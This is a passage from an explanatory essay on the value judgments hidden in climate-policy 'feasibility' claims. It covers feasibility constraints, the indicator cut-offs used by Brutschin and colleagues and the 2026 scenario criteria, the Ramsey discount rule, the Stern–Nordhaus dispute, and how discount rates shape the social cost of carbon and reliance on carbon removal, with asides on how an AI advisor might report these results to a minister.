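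The choice of actor can also cause problems. "The world" can't try to do anything, and the sample claim doesn't name an actor at all. Southwood points out that even if every member of a group can do its part, the members may be unable to work together as success requires. For example, each government might be able to cut its emissions if the others did too, even though no negotiation could get them all to agree. Both longer sentences above assume that governments cooperate, but a minister who controls one country's policy also needs to know what that country could achieve if the others didn't.

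### What stays fixed, and who could change it

Other philosophers focus on Y, the things held fixed. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens (2012) argues that feasibility is a restricted kind of possibility. Some restriction is necessary, since no law of logic or nature stops one person from ending world poverty alone. In the version Southwood discusses, an outcome is feasible only if people could bring it about with the resources they have now, including technology, institutions and motivation as well as money.

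Southwood raises two difficulties with Wiens's condition. First, it isn't sufficient for feasibility, because a person could win ten lotteries in a day with the resources they have now, but nobody would call that feasible. Second, to count motivation as a resource, an analyst has to know what people can be motivated to do, which is nearly as hard to settle as feasibility itself. For example, if few people currently want to eat less meat, the analyst could treat this as a fixed limit or as a choice they might make differently next year.

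*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) defines "feasible" as "do-able under realistic assumptions" and uses the example of Anna crossing a lake to distinguish it from "plausible" and "probable". Her crossing is plausible if we assume she gets a boat and learns to sail, feasible if she already has a boat and is learning, and probable if she can already sail it and needs something from the other shore. On this definition, a feasibility claim needs evidence for its assumptions, while a plausible scenario only needs assumptions that are consistent with each other.

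Whether an assumption is realistic depends partly on who is asking. Jewell and Cherp discuss a study by Jenkins, who estimated that the highest carbon price American businesses and consumers would tolerate was about a hundredth of the estimated damage from carbon emissions. Jenkins concluded that a price matching the full damage was politically infeasible and that the country also needed other climate policies. Because the study is advice for policymakers, it treats the reactions of businesses and consumers as fixed and policymakers' choices as open. A group that campaigns to change consumers' minds would treat the same resistance as something it could try to reduce.

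An AI advisor often doesn't know who is asking, so it could easily make either of two mistakes that Jewell and Cherp warn against. It can limit people's choices too early by treating their own decisions as fixed, or it can assume that they control things they don't.

The minister can therefore sort each constraint in the longer sentence by kind and ask who could change it.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Who could change it |
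|---|---|---|
| Logical | The world can't exceed its carbon budget, remove nothing and still be within the budget | Nobody |
| Physical | Each extra tonne of CO2 causes some warming | Nobody |
| Technical | Factories can build only so many wind turbines a year | Manufacturers and those who fund them, over several years |
| Economic | The plan must cost less than 5 per cent of GDP | Whoever set the limit |
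| Institutional | The environment ministry has too few inspectors to enforce the law | The government, perhaps with foreign aid |
| Political | Parliament would vote against the closures | Members of parliament, parties and voters |

Many real constraints belong in more than one row. A shortage of turbine factories is a technical constraint this year, but it may exist because governments declined to order turbines five years ago. The last column is usually more useful than the first because it shows the minister whom to talk to. Only constraints in the top two rows justify saying "cannot" without mentioning people's decisions.

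### Keeping feasibility apart from desirability

Some philosophers define a feasible outcome as one that people can achieve without undue moral or practical sacrifice. Southwood objects that we can always grant that something would require a terrible sacrifice and still ask whether it is feasible. The distinction also matters for decisions, because there is no point in considering an infeasible option, whereas one that requires great sacrifice may still be the best if the alternatives are worse. That could easily be true of climate policy, since missing the 2 °C target would also do serious harm.

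Southwood also reports unpublished research with Matthew Lindauer on how people use the word "feasible". People tend to deny that an option is feasible when it has serious costs, but this tendency can go away when the costs are stated explicitly. Perhaps they call the option infeasible because they want to register its costs, and stop when they have a better way to do that. So people may judge feasibility more accurately when an AI advisor lists the costs separately.

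Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021) also want to separate feasibility from desirability in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*. They use feasibility to mean what societies have the capacity to achieve in a given period, and desirability to mean how well an outcome fits goals such as reducing hunger and protecting nature. People with different goals can then use the same feasibility assessment.

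Hollnaicher disagrees and wants moral considerations included. On this "thick" conception, the fact that a pathway would take farmland from people who need it for food could count against its feasibility, even if nobody could stop it. Sevekari, Brown and colleagues give a more practical reason for including morality in *Justice can and should become a part of feasibility assessments for climate mitigation policies*. They argue that climate policies can seriously affect vulnerable people, and that ignoring this may make the policies less likely to succeed as well as less desirable.

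Those who want to keep feasibility separate from value judgments can accept part of this. If unfair closures would set off strikes that stop the plan, the strikes are a constraint like any other, and an advisor can forecast them without judging whether the closures are unfair. But this covers only injustices that their victims can resist. People with no vote and no union may suffer a great deal without delaying the plan. The best reason for a thick conception of feasibility is that an assessment that counts only obstacles will rate a plan as more feasible the weaker its victims are.

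Even so, an AI advisor should probably keep feasibility and desirability apart. A minister who hears "not feasible" is likely to stop considering the option, and won't know whether the advisor ruled it out for lack of steel or because of an ethical objection that the minister might not share. But the advisor then has to report the harm to powerless people as prominently as the feasibility rating, because postponing the question of desirability in practice leaves the harm out. Beath (2025) takes a step in this direction by suggesting that assessments of large scenario collections should cover desirability as well as feasibility.

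Philosophers may not need to settle on one definition. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that judgments of feasibility can and should serve several useful purposes in political debate. A minister might use them to rule out options or to identify which obstacle to tackle first. Restating the claim in full suits both uses because it lets readers with different definitions see what they disagree about.

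### The price inside a ceiling

The entry for cost is often a ceiling. Suppose the invented country's health ministry can choose one of three programmes to reduce deaths from air pollution.

| Programme | Cost (€ billion) | Lives saved | Extra cost per extra life saved, compared with the next smaller programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 100 | – |
| Medium | 5 | 180 | €25 million |
| Large | 8 | 240 | €50 million |

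An analyst reports that nothing above €6 billion is feasible, which rules out the large programme. The ministry picks the medium one because it saves more lives than the small one. Nobody has mentioned the value of a life, but the medium programme costs €2 billion more than the small one and saves 80 more people, so choosing it makes sense only if saving a life is worth at least €25 million. The large programme would cost €3 billion more than the medium one and save 60 more people, so turning it down makes sense only if saving a life is worth no more than €50 million. If the ministry could also do nothing, the minimum rises to about €28 million, which is what the medium programme costs for each of the 180 lives it saves.

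Economists call the gain from loosening a constraint by one unit its shadow price. Suppose a ministry can spend any amount up to a budget B, and L(B) is the largest number of lives it can save with that budget. The shadow price of the budget is then the slope dL/dB, the extra lives saved per extra euro. Dividing 1 by that slope gives the cost of saving one more life, which is the trade-off implied by stopping at B. With only three programmes, the gains come in jumps. Raising the budget from €6 billion to €7 billion saves no more lives, while raising it to €8 billion saves 60 more.

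A minister who thinks saving a life is worth €60 million would want the large programme, and should object to the word "feasible" here. The cap on job losses in the first example likewise made the country pay €500,000 for each job spared, though nobody had proposed that price.

Sometimes, though, a ceiling doesn't reflect how anyone values a life. Parliament may have voted €6 billion before anybody had thought of the large programme, or lenders may have refused to provide more. The money may also have a better use. If another €3 billion spent on hospitals would save 100 people, at €30 million each, then even the minister who values a life at €60 million should prefer the hospitals to the large programme. So the range of €25 million to €50 million is only a reason to ask where the ceiling came from. The ceiling was a value judgment if it was chosen because €8 billion "seemed too much".

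Cost-benefit analysis replaces the ceiling with an explicit price per life, which exposes this judgment but leaves many others. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* introduces an essay in which Adam Finkel of the University of Pennsylvania discusses 65 value-laden decisions that analysts have to make. For each one, he explains how analysts usually make it, how they justify or hide it, and what they could do instead. Brian Mannix of George Washington University sees cost-benefit analysis more favourably, as a largely objective way to find out what the public values. Finkel replies, in effect, that the method can do this only if analysts handle their own value judgments well.

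### Twenty-four indicators and their cut-offs

The five-dimensional framework mentioned at the start is based on a study by Brutschin and colleagues. Their study is a good real example because they published their cut-offs. They applied the framework to the scenarios the IPCC had collected for its 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, some of which have targets of 2 °C or more.

They chose 24 indicators across the five dimensions, such as the growth of wind power and the fall in energy demand. For each indicator and decade, they rated their concern about a scenario as low, medium or high. IIASA's *Finding a feasible path* (2021), a policy brief on the study, explains the levels. Low concern means the literature documents changes of this size. Medium concern means researchers could plausibly extrapolate the change from what they know now. High concern means the speed of change is unprecedented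 and speculative.

The table gives the cut-offs for their economic indicators, along with the figures for an invented pathway in a single decade.

| Indicator | Medium concern from | High concern from | Where the cut-offs come from | Invented pathway | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | $60 | $120 | Their own analysis of World Bank data | $100 | Medium |
| GDP loss compared with no climate policy | 5% | 10% | Analogy with spending in the Covid-19 pandemic | 4% | Low |
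| Energy investment compared with no climate policy | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | Various reports and studies | 1.3 times | Medium |
| Coal power retired early | 20% | 50% | Their own analysis of existing coal plants | 45% | Medium |

They also set a cut-off for a fivefold rise in the carbon price within a decade. Carbon prices are in present-value terms, so the ratings also depend on a discount rate.

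Brutschin and colleagues combine the ratings using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, the invented pathway scores (2 × 1 × 2 × 2)<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.68. Suppose another analyst thinks that retiring 40 per cent of coal power early is already a high concern. That would be reasonable, since the average coal plant in China and India was only about 11 or 12 years old at the time of their paper. The last rating rises from 2 to 3, and the score becomes 12<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.86. If an AI advisor calls every pathway with a score above 1.75 "not feasible", the new rating changes the pathway from feasible to infeasible, even though it closes the same number of coal plants.

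The levels also discard information. Retiring 21 per cent of coal power early and retiring 49 per cent both count as medium concern, while going from 49 to 51 per cent raises the level of concern. A minister who sees only the final score can't tell whether the pathway is near a cut-off.

The choice of average also affects the result. Brutschin and colleagues explain that the geometric mean, which the Human Development Index also uses, makes it harder for one dimension to compensate for another. This is true in the index, where high numbers are good, but the effect is the opposite when high numbers mean greater concern. A pathway with four medium ratings scores 2, while one with two low and two high ratings scores 1.73, although the ordinary average is 2 for both. So the pathway with two severe obstacles looks more feasible than the one with four moderate ones. Numbering the levels the other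 way, with 3 for low concern, would reverse the ranking. Someone who thinks a single severe obstacle can make a plan fail would use the worst rating instead of either average.

### What past behaviour can show

Brutschin and colleagues took most of their cut-offs from their own analyses of data, which is better than guessing. But what people have done depends on what they were willing to do as well as what they were able to do. The GDP cut-offs come from comparing climate policy with the pandemic, when governments spent enormous sums because they thought the emergency justified it. An analyst who had used wartime spending instead would have set the cut-offs much higher. Neither emergency shows the most an economy can give up.

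The coal cut-offs raise the same problem. According to IIASA, the countries that have retired coal plants early are mainly wealthy ones with old plants and relatively transparent, independent governments. This suggests partly that early retirement is hard and partly that few other governments have wanted it. As with Australia and Tuvalu, the lack of a precedent is weak evidence that an attempt would fail.

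Some indicators have little history to draw on. Brutschin and colleagues say that evidence is especially scarce for changes in behaviour and for emerging technologies. One of those technologies is BECCS (burning crops for energy and burying the CO2), the kind of technology described as indispensable in the sample claim. Based on analogies and related studies, Brutschin and colleagues rate BECCS as a medium concern if its share of electricity grows by 2 percentage points in a decade, and as a high concern at 5 points. The figures for wind and solar power are 10 and 20 points. They are stricter with BECCS partly because it needs large, complicated plants, which they expect companies to build more slowly than wind turbines and solar panels.

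They also had to decide which harms to count. The IPCC's 2018 report had assessed options on six dimensions, including an ecological one. Brutschin and colleagues left that one out because they think damage to nature belongs with desirability, along with effects on health, hunger, poverty and inequality. This follows from their definition, but they don't apply the distinction evenly. They count a fall in GDP as a feasibility concern but not a rise in hunger, although people would rather avoid both and either can turn them against a policy. An AI advisor that quotes only the feasibility score will therefore warn the minister about lost income but not about hunger.

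The vast majority of the scenarios stayed within geophysical limits on wind, solar and biomass energy. The largest concern by far in the 1.5 °C scenarios was institutional. Brutschin and colleagues rate this concern by comparing how fast a region cuts emissions with the quality of its government, which they project from income, education and gender equality. Models tend to place cuts where they are cheapest, often in poorer regions whose governments may be unable to carry them out. But this constraint depends heavily on what other countries do. IIASA suggests that richer countries could take on more of the cuts or pay for education and stronger institutions elsewhere. Calling the scenarios "not feasible" would be misleading if the obstacle is that rich countries have not offered enough help.

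Brutschin and colleagues describe their framework as a tool for finding problems and don't present its ratings as a final judgment on what is feasible. They built a public website where users can change every cut-off and see the effect. They report that making all the cut-offs stricter may increase the overall level of concern but doesn't change the main trends, one of which is that delaying climate action raises total concern over the century.

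This is a good defence of the study, and other modellers should copy the website, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about value judgments. Tightening every cut-off at once tests whether the general pattern survives, but an argument over two pathways often depends on a single indicator, like coal in the example above. The website also helps only people who use it. When an AI advisor gives a minister the results in one sentence, the minister won't see that the cut-offs can be adjusted unless the advisor mentions it.

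### The modellers' 2026 criteria

The modelling community has since published a shared set of cut-offs in *Scenario Evaluation Criteria* (Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026). The set is available in machine-readable form through the IAMC, the modellers' consortium, so that different research groups can apply the same standards. It is part of the Scenario Compass Initiative, which the Bezos Earth Fund supports.

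The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Summary* defines three classes of criteria. Historical vetting checks whether a scenario matches what has already happened, and a scenario that fails is or has become impossible. Feasibility concerns apply to scenarios that depart strongly from announced projects, market forecasts or expected growth rates. Such departures are "not strictly impossible" but would need unusual rates of construction. Sustainability concerns apply to scenarios that are undesirable for environmental or social reasons other than climate change. An advisor who kept these classes apart would avoid much of the confusion in the sample claim.

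The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Thresholds* gives some quantities one cut-off for feasibility and another for sustainability. Deforestation is a sustainability concern above zero, but a feasibility concern only above 16 million hectares a year in 2030, a rate equal to the highest in recent decades. A scenario with 1,600 gigawatts of hydropower in 2030 raises no global feasibility concern, because it is below the cut-off of about 1,728 gigawatts, but it raises a high sustainability concern, because it is above that cut-off of 1,500. The minister needs both results to see that the world could probably build the dams and that they would harm rivers.

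Unlike Brutschin and colleagues, Verpoort and colleagues set no cut-offs for GDP losses, carbon prices or the quality of government. Their feasibility criteria mostly concern how fast people can build things, and some are well justified. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Descriptions* explain that nuclear, hydropower and carbon-capture projects usually take at least five years to plan and build, so projects that nobody has announced yet will not be running by 2030. Politicians can do little to change that by then.

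The cut-offs for wind power depend more on policy. They start from a market forecast that includes government targets and planned auctions, and then allow for a wide margin of error. A minister who could order a new auction isn't bound by a forecast that assumes no such auction. The forecast is still useful to a bank deciding whether to finance a turbine factory, because the bank can't order auctions.

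The modellers sometimes had to choose between conflicting studies. They follow the IPCC in rating bioenergy use as a medium sustainability concern above 100 exajoules a year and a high concern above 245, but they also cite a 2024 study that puts medium risk at 50 and high risk at 120. A scenario that uses 130 exajoules a year is therefore a medium concern by the IPCC's standard and a high concern by the 2024 study's, which matters for proposals to burn crops for carbon removal.

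A rating may also reflect a problem with the data. The solar capacity reported for several older models was far lower than their figures for solar power implied, so their feasibility concerns were rated high. The modellers corrected this by lowering the level of concern to medium when the scenario generated enough solar power. An AI system that collected the original ratings without the correction would have mistaken a reporting error for evidence about solar power.

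Counting scenarios can mislead as well. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Methodology* warns that the collection contains whatever studies were available, so nobody can infer a result's probability from the number of scenarios that show it. If nine in ten scenarios use large-scale carbon removal, that doesn't mean the minister has a 10 per cent chance of managing without it.

The criteria apply to carbon removal too. A scenario is a medium concern if the world captures and stores more than about 190 million tonnes of CO2 a year in 2030, and a high concern above 458 million. The higher figure is 10 per cent more than the total for all projects running, under construction or announced. For 2040 the cut-off is 4.3 billion tonnes, which assumes that companies double their existing plans and that 45 per cent of the projects fail. For machines that take CO2 directly from the air, the cut-off is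 4.9 billion tonnes in 2050, which assumes that they spread as fast as technologies such as solar panels did.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish a categorical test of whether an option is feasible at all from a comparative test of whether it is more feasible than another. The sample claim applies only the categorical test, and only to pathways without large-scale removal. A minister choosing between the Rapid and Gradual plans needs the comparative test. If the advisor applies the cut-off for high concern to a ten-year coal phase-out, it should also apply it to the removal that the Gradual plan relies on, and report both results.

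## Check how future and distant people are weighted

The Rapid plan spends all of its €40 billion in the next few years. The Gradual plan spends €20 billion soon and €40 billion on carbon removal forty years from now, when many taxpayers will be people not yet born. To compare the plans, an analyst has to decide how much a euro in forty years counts against a euro today. Analysts usually do this with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. If the costs given earlier are undiscounted, the Gradual plan costs €42.9 billion in today's terms at a rate of 1.4 per cent, slightly more than the Rapid plan, but only €24.7 billion at 5.5 per cent.

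Suppose the analyst uses 5.5 per cent and calls any plan above €30 billion infeasible. The Gradual plan passes and the Rapid plan fails. (The Cushioned plan relies on even more removal, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.) An AI advisor could then report that the country can't meet its target without large-scale carbon removal. At 1.4 per cent, neither plan would pass, and the minister would probably question the ceiling. Both rates come from famous work on climate change, and they differ mostly because of value judgments.

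### The Ramsey rule

Economists often build a discount rate from a formula that dates back to Frank Ramsey's work in 1928. Suppose society gives up one euro of consumption today, invests it, and gets back 1 + r euros a year later. The formula gives the lowest return r that makes this worthwhile.

There are two reasons to ask for a return above zero. First, society may count well-being for less simply because it comes later. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), measures how much less. Second, people may be richer next year, and an extra euro does less for a richer person. Economists usually assume that an extra euro is worth c<sup>−η</sup> to someone who consumes c. Doubling a person's consumption then halves the value of an extra euro if η (eta) is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

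Let g be the growth of consumption per person. The rule then follows in four steps:

1. Giving up a euro today costs c<sup>−η</sup>.
2. Next year people consume c(1 + g), so each euro they get back is worth [c(1 + g)]<sup>−η</sup>, which society divides by 1 + δ because it comes a year later.
3. Society breaks even when c<sup>−η</sup> = (1 + r) × [c(1 + g)]<sup>−η</sup> / (1 + δ), which simplifies to 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)<sup>η</sup>.
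4. When the rates are small, this is very close to r = δ + ηg.

Growth is a forecast that events can prove wrong, while δ and η express values. A δ above zero means a person's suffering counts for less because that person was born later. A high η means society strongly dislikes inequality, so it is reluctant to make sacrifices for descendants who will be richer. If the descendants turn out to be poorer, a high η gives their consumption more weight. With δ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and consumption shrinking by 1 per cent a year, the discount rate is −0.5 per cent, and a future euro counts for more than a present one.

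### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these numbers began when the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed climate change for the British government in 2006 and called for deep, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale, who had been modelling the same problem for decades, recommended a slower start. The table shows their parameters and the present value, at each rate, of a million dollars of damage in 100 years.

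| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus's 2007 model | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Stern's values, Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2.0% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Nordhaus's values, Stern's growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 |

The last two rows show the effects of the forecast and the values separately. Stern's rate would have risen by 0.7 points if he had accepted Nordhaus's growth forecast, and by 2.7 points if he had accepted Nordhaus's values instead.

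The 5.5 per cent applies to the first decades, when growth is fastest. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives 4.5 per cent as Nordhaus's long-term rate, which is what his values imply if growth slows to 1.5 per cent. Even at this lower rate, the million dollars of damage is worth about $12,000 today.

Nordhaus's DICE is a small climate-economy model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change* (2016), he chooses δ and η so that the model's savings and returns on investment resemble those in the real economy. He calls this approach descriptive.

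The best reason for using market returns is that the money has other uses. At 4.5 per cent, €1 million grows to about €82 million in a century. If a climate project costing €1 million would spare people €50 million of damage 100 years from now, they would be better off if we invested the money and left them the proceeds. This holds however much we care about them. But it assumes that somebody will invest the money for a century and pass it on to the people whom climate change harms. If the minister cancels the project and cuts taxes instead, those people may get neither the protection nor the €82 million.

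Nordhaus also objected to experts choosing values for everyone else. In 2007 he accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Market rates at least reflect the choices of millions of people.

But those people were choosing for themselves, and mostly about their own lifetimes. People not yet born don't borrow, lend or bid. Interest rates are facts, but using them to decide how much harm to leave to the unborn is an ethical choice. Northwestern economist Charles Manski makes the related point in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) that researchers can't ask future people what they want. They could ask living people how to treat future generations, but in practice they choose the discount rate themselves.

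The two sides are partly answering different questions. Market returns show what else the minister's money could earn, which any sensible comparison needs, but not what the living owe to later generations. Nordhaus's own work supports this distinction. When he tested how uncertainty affects his results, he varied growth, climate sensitivity and damage but left out the discount rate because, he reasoned, it reflects preferences.

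### The current DICE model

Nordhaus now works on DICE with Lint Barrage of ETH Zurich. In a draft of the latest version, described in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), they lowered δ from 1.5 to 1 per cent and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5 because market interest rates had fallen. That reason makes sense if δ helps to describe markets, but it would be a strange reason to care more about people in the next century. Barrage and Nordhaus compare themselves to a marine biologist who studies what whales eat without judging whether it is fair, and say that their approach doesn't show that a policy is socially desirable.

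The final, published version of *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) handles discounting differently, starting from a risk-free return of 2 per cent. The model's code sets δ at 0.1 per cent, the same as Stern's, and η at 0.95, so growth of about 2 per cent gives that return. The paper then adds 2.5 percentage points for risk, making the near-term rate 4.5 per cent. That rate declines later, partly because growth is uncertain.

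The 2.5 points are half of the 5 per cent that investors have historically earned for bearing the risks of the whole economy. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that climate projects carry half of that risk, so they tend to pay off more when the economy is doing well. If the payoffs were unrelated to the economy, the near-term rate would be 2 per cent. If climate projects worked like insurance and paid off most in bad times, it would be even lower. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for their estimate is thin.

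A minister who asks only about δ would now conclude that DICE treats future people as Stern did, and would miss why its overall rate is still more than three times Stern's. How closely the returns on climate projects follow the economy is a hard factual question, but whether future people should bear more harm because living investors dislike risk is partly a value judgment.

With these settings, the policy that maximises welfare in DICE leads to 2.6 °C of warming by 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus changed the policy's name from "optimal", used in earlier versions, to "cost–benefit optimal" to stress that it rests on standard economic methods and on damage expressed in money. At a constant discount rate of 2 per cent, the 2 °C target also passes the cost–benefit test. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* reports a similar result from an earlier version of DICE, after updating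 its discount rates to match expert opinion and revising its damage estimates and climate science. An AI advisor that says "the economically optimal level of warming is 2.6 °C" has left out the discount rate, on which that figure depends heavily.

### What experts and the public prefer

Drupp and colleagues asked over 200 academics who had published on discounting which risk-free rate a government should use for projects that affect several generations. The median answer was 2 per cent and the mean 2.3 per cent. Answers ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, but over three-quarters of respondents found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

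The experts agreed less about the reasons. The most common value for δ was zero, the median 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent. Most thought that both ethics and market returns should inform the rate, with somewhat more weight on ethics. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's δ, η and growth forecast into the Ramsey rule, the result often differed widely from the rate the same expert had recommended. Many experts wanted to allow for things the simple rule leaves out, such as uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature. Philosophers and economists seem to agree on climate policy paths, but for different reasons, according to a survey of both groups by Nesje, Freeman and colleagues.

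This agreement is useful, but it doesn't settle every decision. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the Gradual plan costs €46.9 billion, about €7 billion more than the Rapid plan. At 3 per cent, it costs €32.3 billion, about €8 billion less than the Rapid plan. The plans cost the same at about 1.75 per cent, in the middle of the range that most experts accept. An advisor should tell the minister about this switching point, because the disagreement that matters is whether the rate should be above or below it.

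Asking the public also raises the problem of how to combine the answers. Suppose one citizen discounts at 1 per cent and another at 7 per cent. For the first, a million euros of damage in 100 years is worth about €370,000 today, and for the second about €1,200. An analyst who averages these valuations gets about €185,000, but one who averages the rates and discounts at 4 per cent gets only about €20,000. Averaging the valuations gives patient people much more influence over how the distant future is valued, because impatient people's valuations are close to zero whatever their exact rate.

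In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) used survey data on 79,273 people in 76 countries to work out the cost that each person's preferences imply for the damage from emitting carbon. The average of these costs was nearly six times the cost implied by average preferences. The average also depended on how people were weighted. It was about $8 per tonne of CO2 if each person counted equally, $9 if each country did, $12 if each dollar of income did, and $15 with weights that favour poor countries.

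These amounts are lower than most estimates, partly because Dong and colleagues found that the average person is more impatient than economists in rich countries, and assumed that people become less vulnerable to climate change as they get richer. The survey asked about private choices over about a year, and Dong and colleagues rescaled the answers to fit those of Drupp's experts, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks governments owe to people in 2100. But they do show that "use the public's values" is an incomplete instruction, because someone has to choose whether to give equal weight to each person or to each dollar.

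### The price of a tonne

The quantity that Dong and colleagues calculated is called the social cost of carbon. It is the discounted value of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne. Governments use it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Because CO2 stays in the air for so long, much of the damage comes late, and the discount rate has a large effect. For a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus calculate these costs in 2019 dollars:

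| Constant discount rate | Social cost per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|
| 5% | $32 |
| 4% | $49 |
| 3% | $87 |
| 2% | $176 |
| 1% | $485 |

Different models of the social cost of CO2 can agree closely when they use the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* describes one model that gives $185 at a near-term rate of 2 per cent. Two advisors who quote $50 and $180 may therefore agree about the climate and the damage, and disagree only about discounting.

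In *Meta-emulation*, Tol (2025) measured the effect across 14,152 published estimates from 446 papers. Raising δ by one percentage point lowers the median estimate by $66 per tonne of carbon, or about $18 per tonne of CO2. At the 95th percentile, it lowers the estimate by about $90 per tonne of CO2. By comparison, if 2.5 °C of warming does extra damage worth 1 per cent of GDP, the median estimate rises by about $5 per tonne of CO2. A one-point change in δ therefore moves the median estimate as much as a change in damage worth more than 3 per cent of GDP.

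Tol also found that published estimates are based on more impatience than surveyed experts favour. Replacing their values of δ with those of Drupp's experts would raise the median by about $6 per tonne of CO2. Even an AI advisor that summarises the literature accurately repeats this assumption when it reports a typical published figure.

Official figures differ just as much.

| Source | Rate | Cost per tonne of CO2 |
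|---|---|---|
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2023, for emissions in 2020 | 2.5% near-term discount rate | $120 |
| | 2% near-term discount rate | $190 |
| | 1.5% near-term discount rate | $340 |
| German Environment Agency, for emissions in 2024 | 1% pure time preference | €300 |
| | 0% pure time preference | €880 |

The EPA's percentages are full discount rates, while the German agency's are values of δ alone, to which it adds a term for growth. Its 0 per cent therefore still discounts the future if people become richer. An AI system that put all five figures on one scale would make the German agency look far more extreme than it is.

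The American figures have lost most of their official force. President Trump withdrew the government's common estimates in January 2025 and told the EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law requires it. Leaving climate damage out of an analysis this way has the same effect as pricing it at zero. The German figures are recommendations for anyone estimating environmental costs, and nobody has to pay them as a tax.

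### From the discount rate to "not feasible"

Models that find the cheapest way to meet a given climate target don't need a social cost of carbon. The target already protects future people, but the discount rate still determines how the work of cutting emissions is divided between them and people alive today.

If removing a tonne of CO2 will cost €300 in sixty years, that is €91 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, but only €16 at 5 per cent. A tonne counts the same against the carbon budget whenever people emit or remove it. A model that uses 5 per cent will therefore replace any cut today that costs more than €16 a tonne with later removal, as long as that removal is available in the model.

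Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, measured how much this matters using WITCH, a large IAM that has supplied many scenarios to the IPCC. They ran it with eight discount rates, seven carbon budgets and three assumptions about removal: none, only BECCS, or both BECCS and machines that take CO2 from the air. The table shows the results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes with both kinds of removal.

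| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020 | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100 | $1,093 | $289 |
| Overshoot, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |
| Year of net-zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |

The overshoot is the CO2 that the world emits beyond the budget and must later remove. Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2 per cent reduces it by about 300 billion tonnes. Changing this one number in the objective has roughly the effect one might expect from a new technology or a stricter treaty. The effect is stronger when a model includes more kinds of removal. Each extra percentage point on the discount rate adds 1.6 percentage points to the overshoot when the model has neither BECCS nor air-capture machines, and 11.7 points when it has both.

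The earlier net-zero date in the last row of the table is easy to misread as a sign of greater ambition. At the higher rate, the world reaches net zero seven years earlier, but it has emitted more by then and has to go much further below zero afterwards. An AI advisor that ranked pathways by their net-zero dates would put these two in the wrong order for anyone who wants to rely less on removal.

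Emmerling and colleagues also found that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, people living in 2080–2110 pay about four times as large a share of their income as people living in 2020–2050. At 2 to 3 per cent, the shares are roughly equal. Detailed models of this kind typically used 5 to 6 per cent, in line with market interest rates, but Emmerling and colleagues recommend 2 to 3 per cent. Market rates are still relevant to these models because private investors who pay them will finance many of the power stations. Some economists would therefore use one rate to predict what investors do and another to judge what society should do, but the models use one rate for both.

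In principle, a discount rate can't make a target unreachable, because it is part of the model's objective, not its constraints. Yet 4 of the 168 WITCH runs came back as infeasible, all at the highest or lowest discount rates and without air-capture machines. Emmerling and colleagues recalibrated the model for each rate, so the modelled economy may have differed in these runs. Alternatively, the solver may have failed at extreme settings.

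The discount rate more often affects feasibility claims indirectly. At 5 per cent, the cheapest pathways rely heavily on carbon removal, and an AI system that summarises them can easily turn "the cheapest pathways use removal" into "the target needs removal". A pathway with little removal may also have been feasible in the same model but ranked lower.

The claim can also become true if governments follow the high-rate pathways. Those pathways give future people less weight, so governments would make smaller cuts now. Once the world had used up its carbon budget, those future people really would need carbon removal to meet the target.

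The discount rate also affects how future carbon prices compare with Brutschin and colleagues' cut-offs of $60 and $120. A price of $500 in forty years is worth $71 today at 5 per cent, a medium concern, and $226 at 2 per cent, a high concern. Here a lower rate makes climate policy look less feasible, so a minister can't assume that a lower rate always makes it look more feasible.

Some claims of infeasibility have little to do with discounting. In 2016, Nordhaus wrote that the 2 °C target "appears to be infeasible" with reasonably accessible technologies. Energi og Klima's *Have we discounted our future?* reproduces a summary that nearly matches the sample claim, in which the target is "not feasible" in DICE unless technologies allow negative emissions by mid-century. The model did not allow negative emissions until after 2150. Even so, when Nordhaus assumed the fastest cuts he thought possible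 in any circumstances, he found about a 40 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C in 2100. He considered cuts that fast politically unrealistic.

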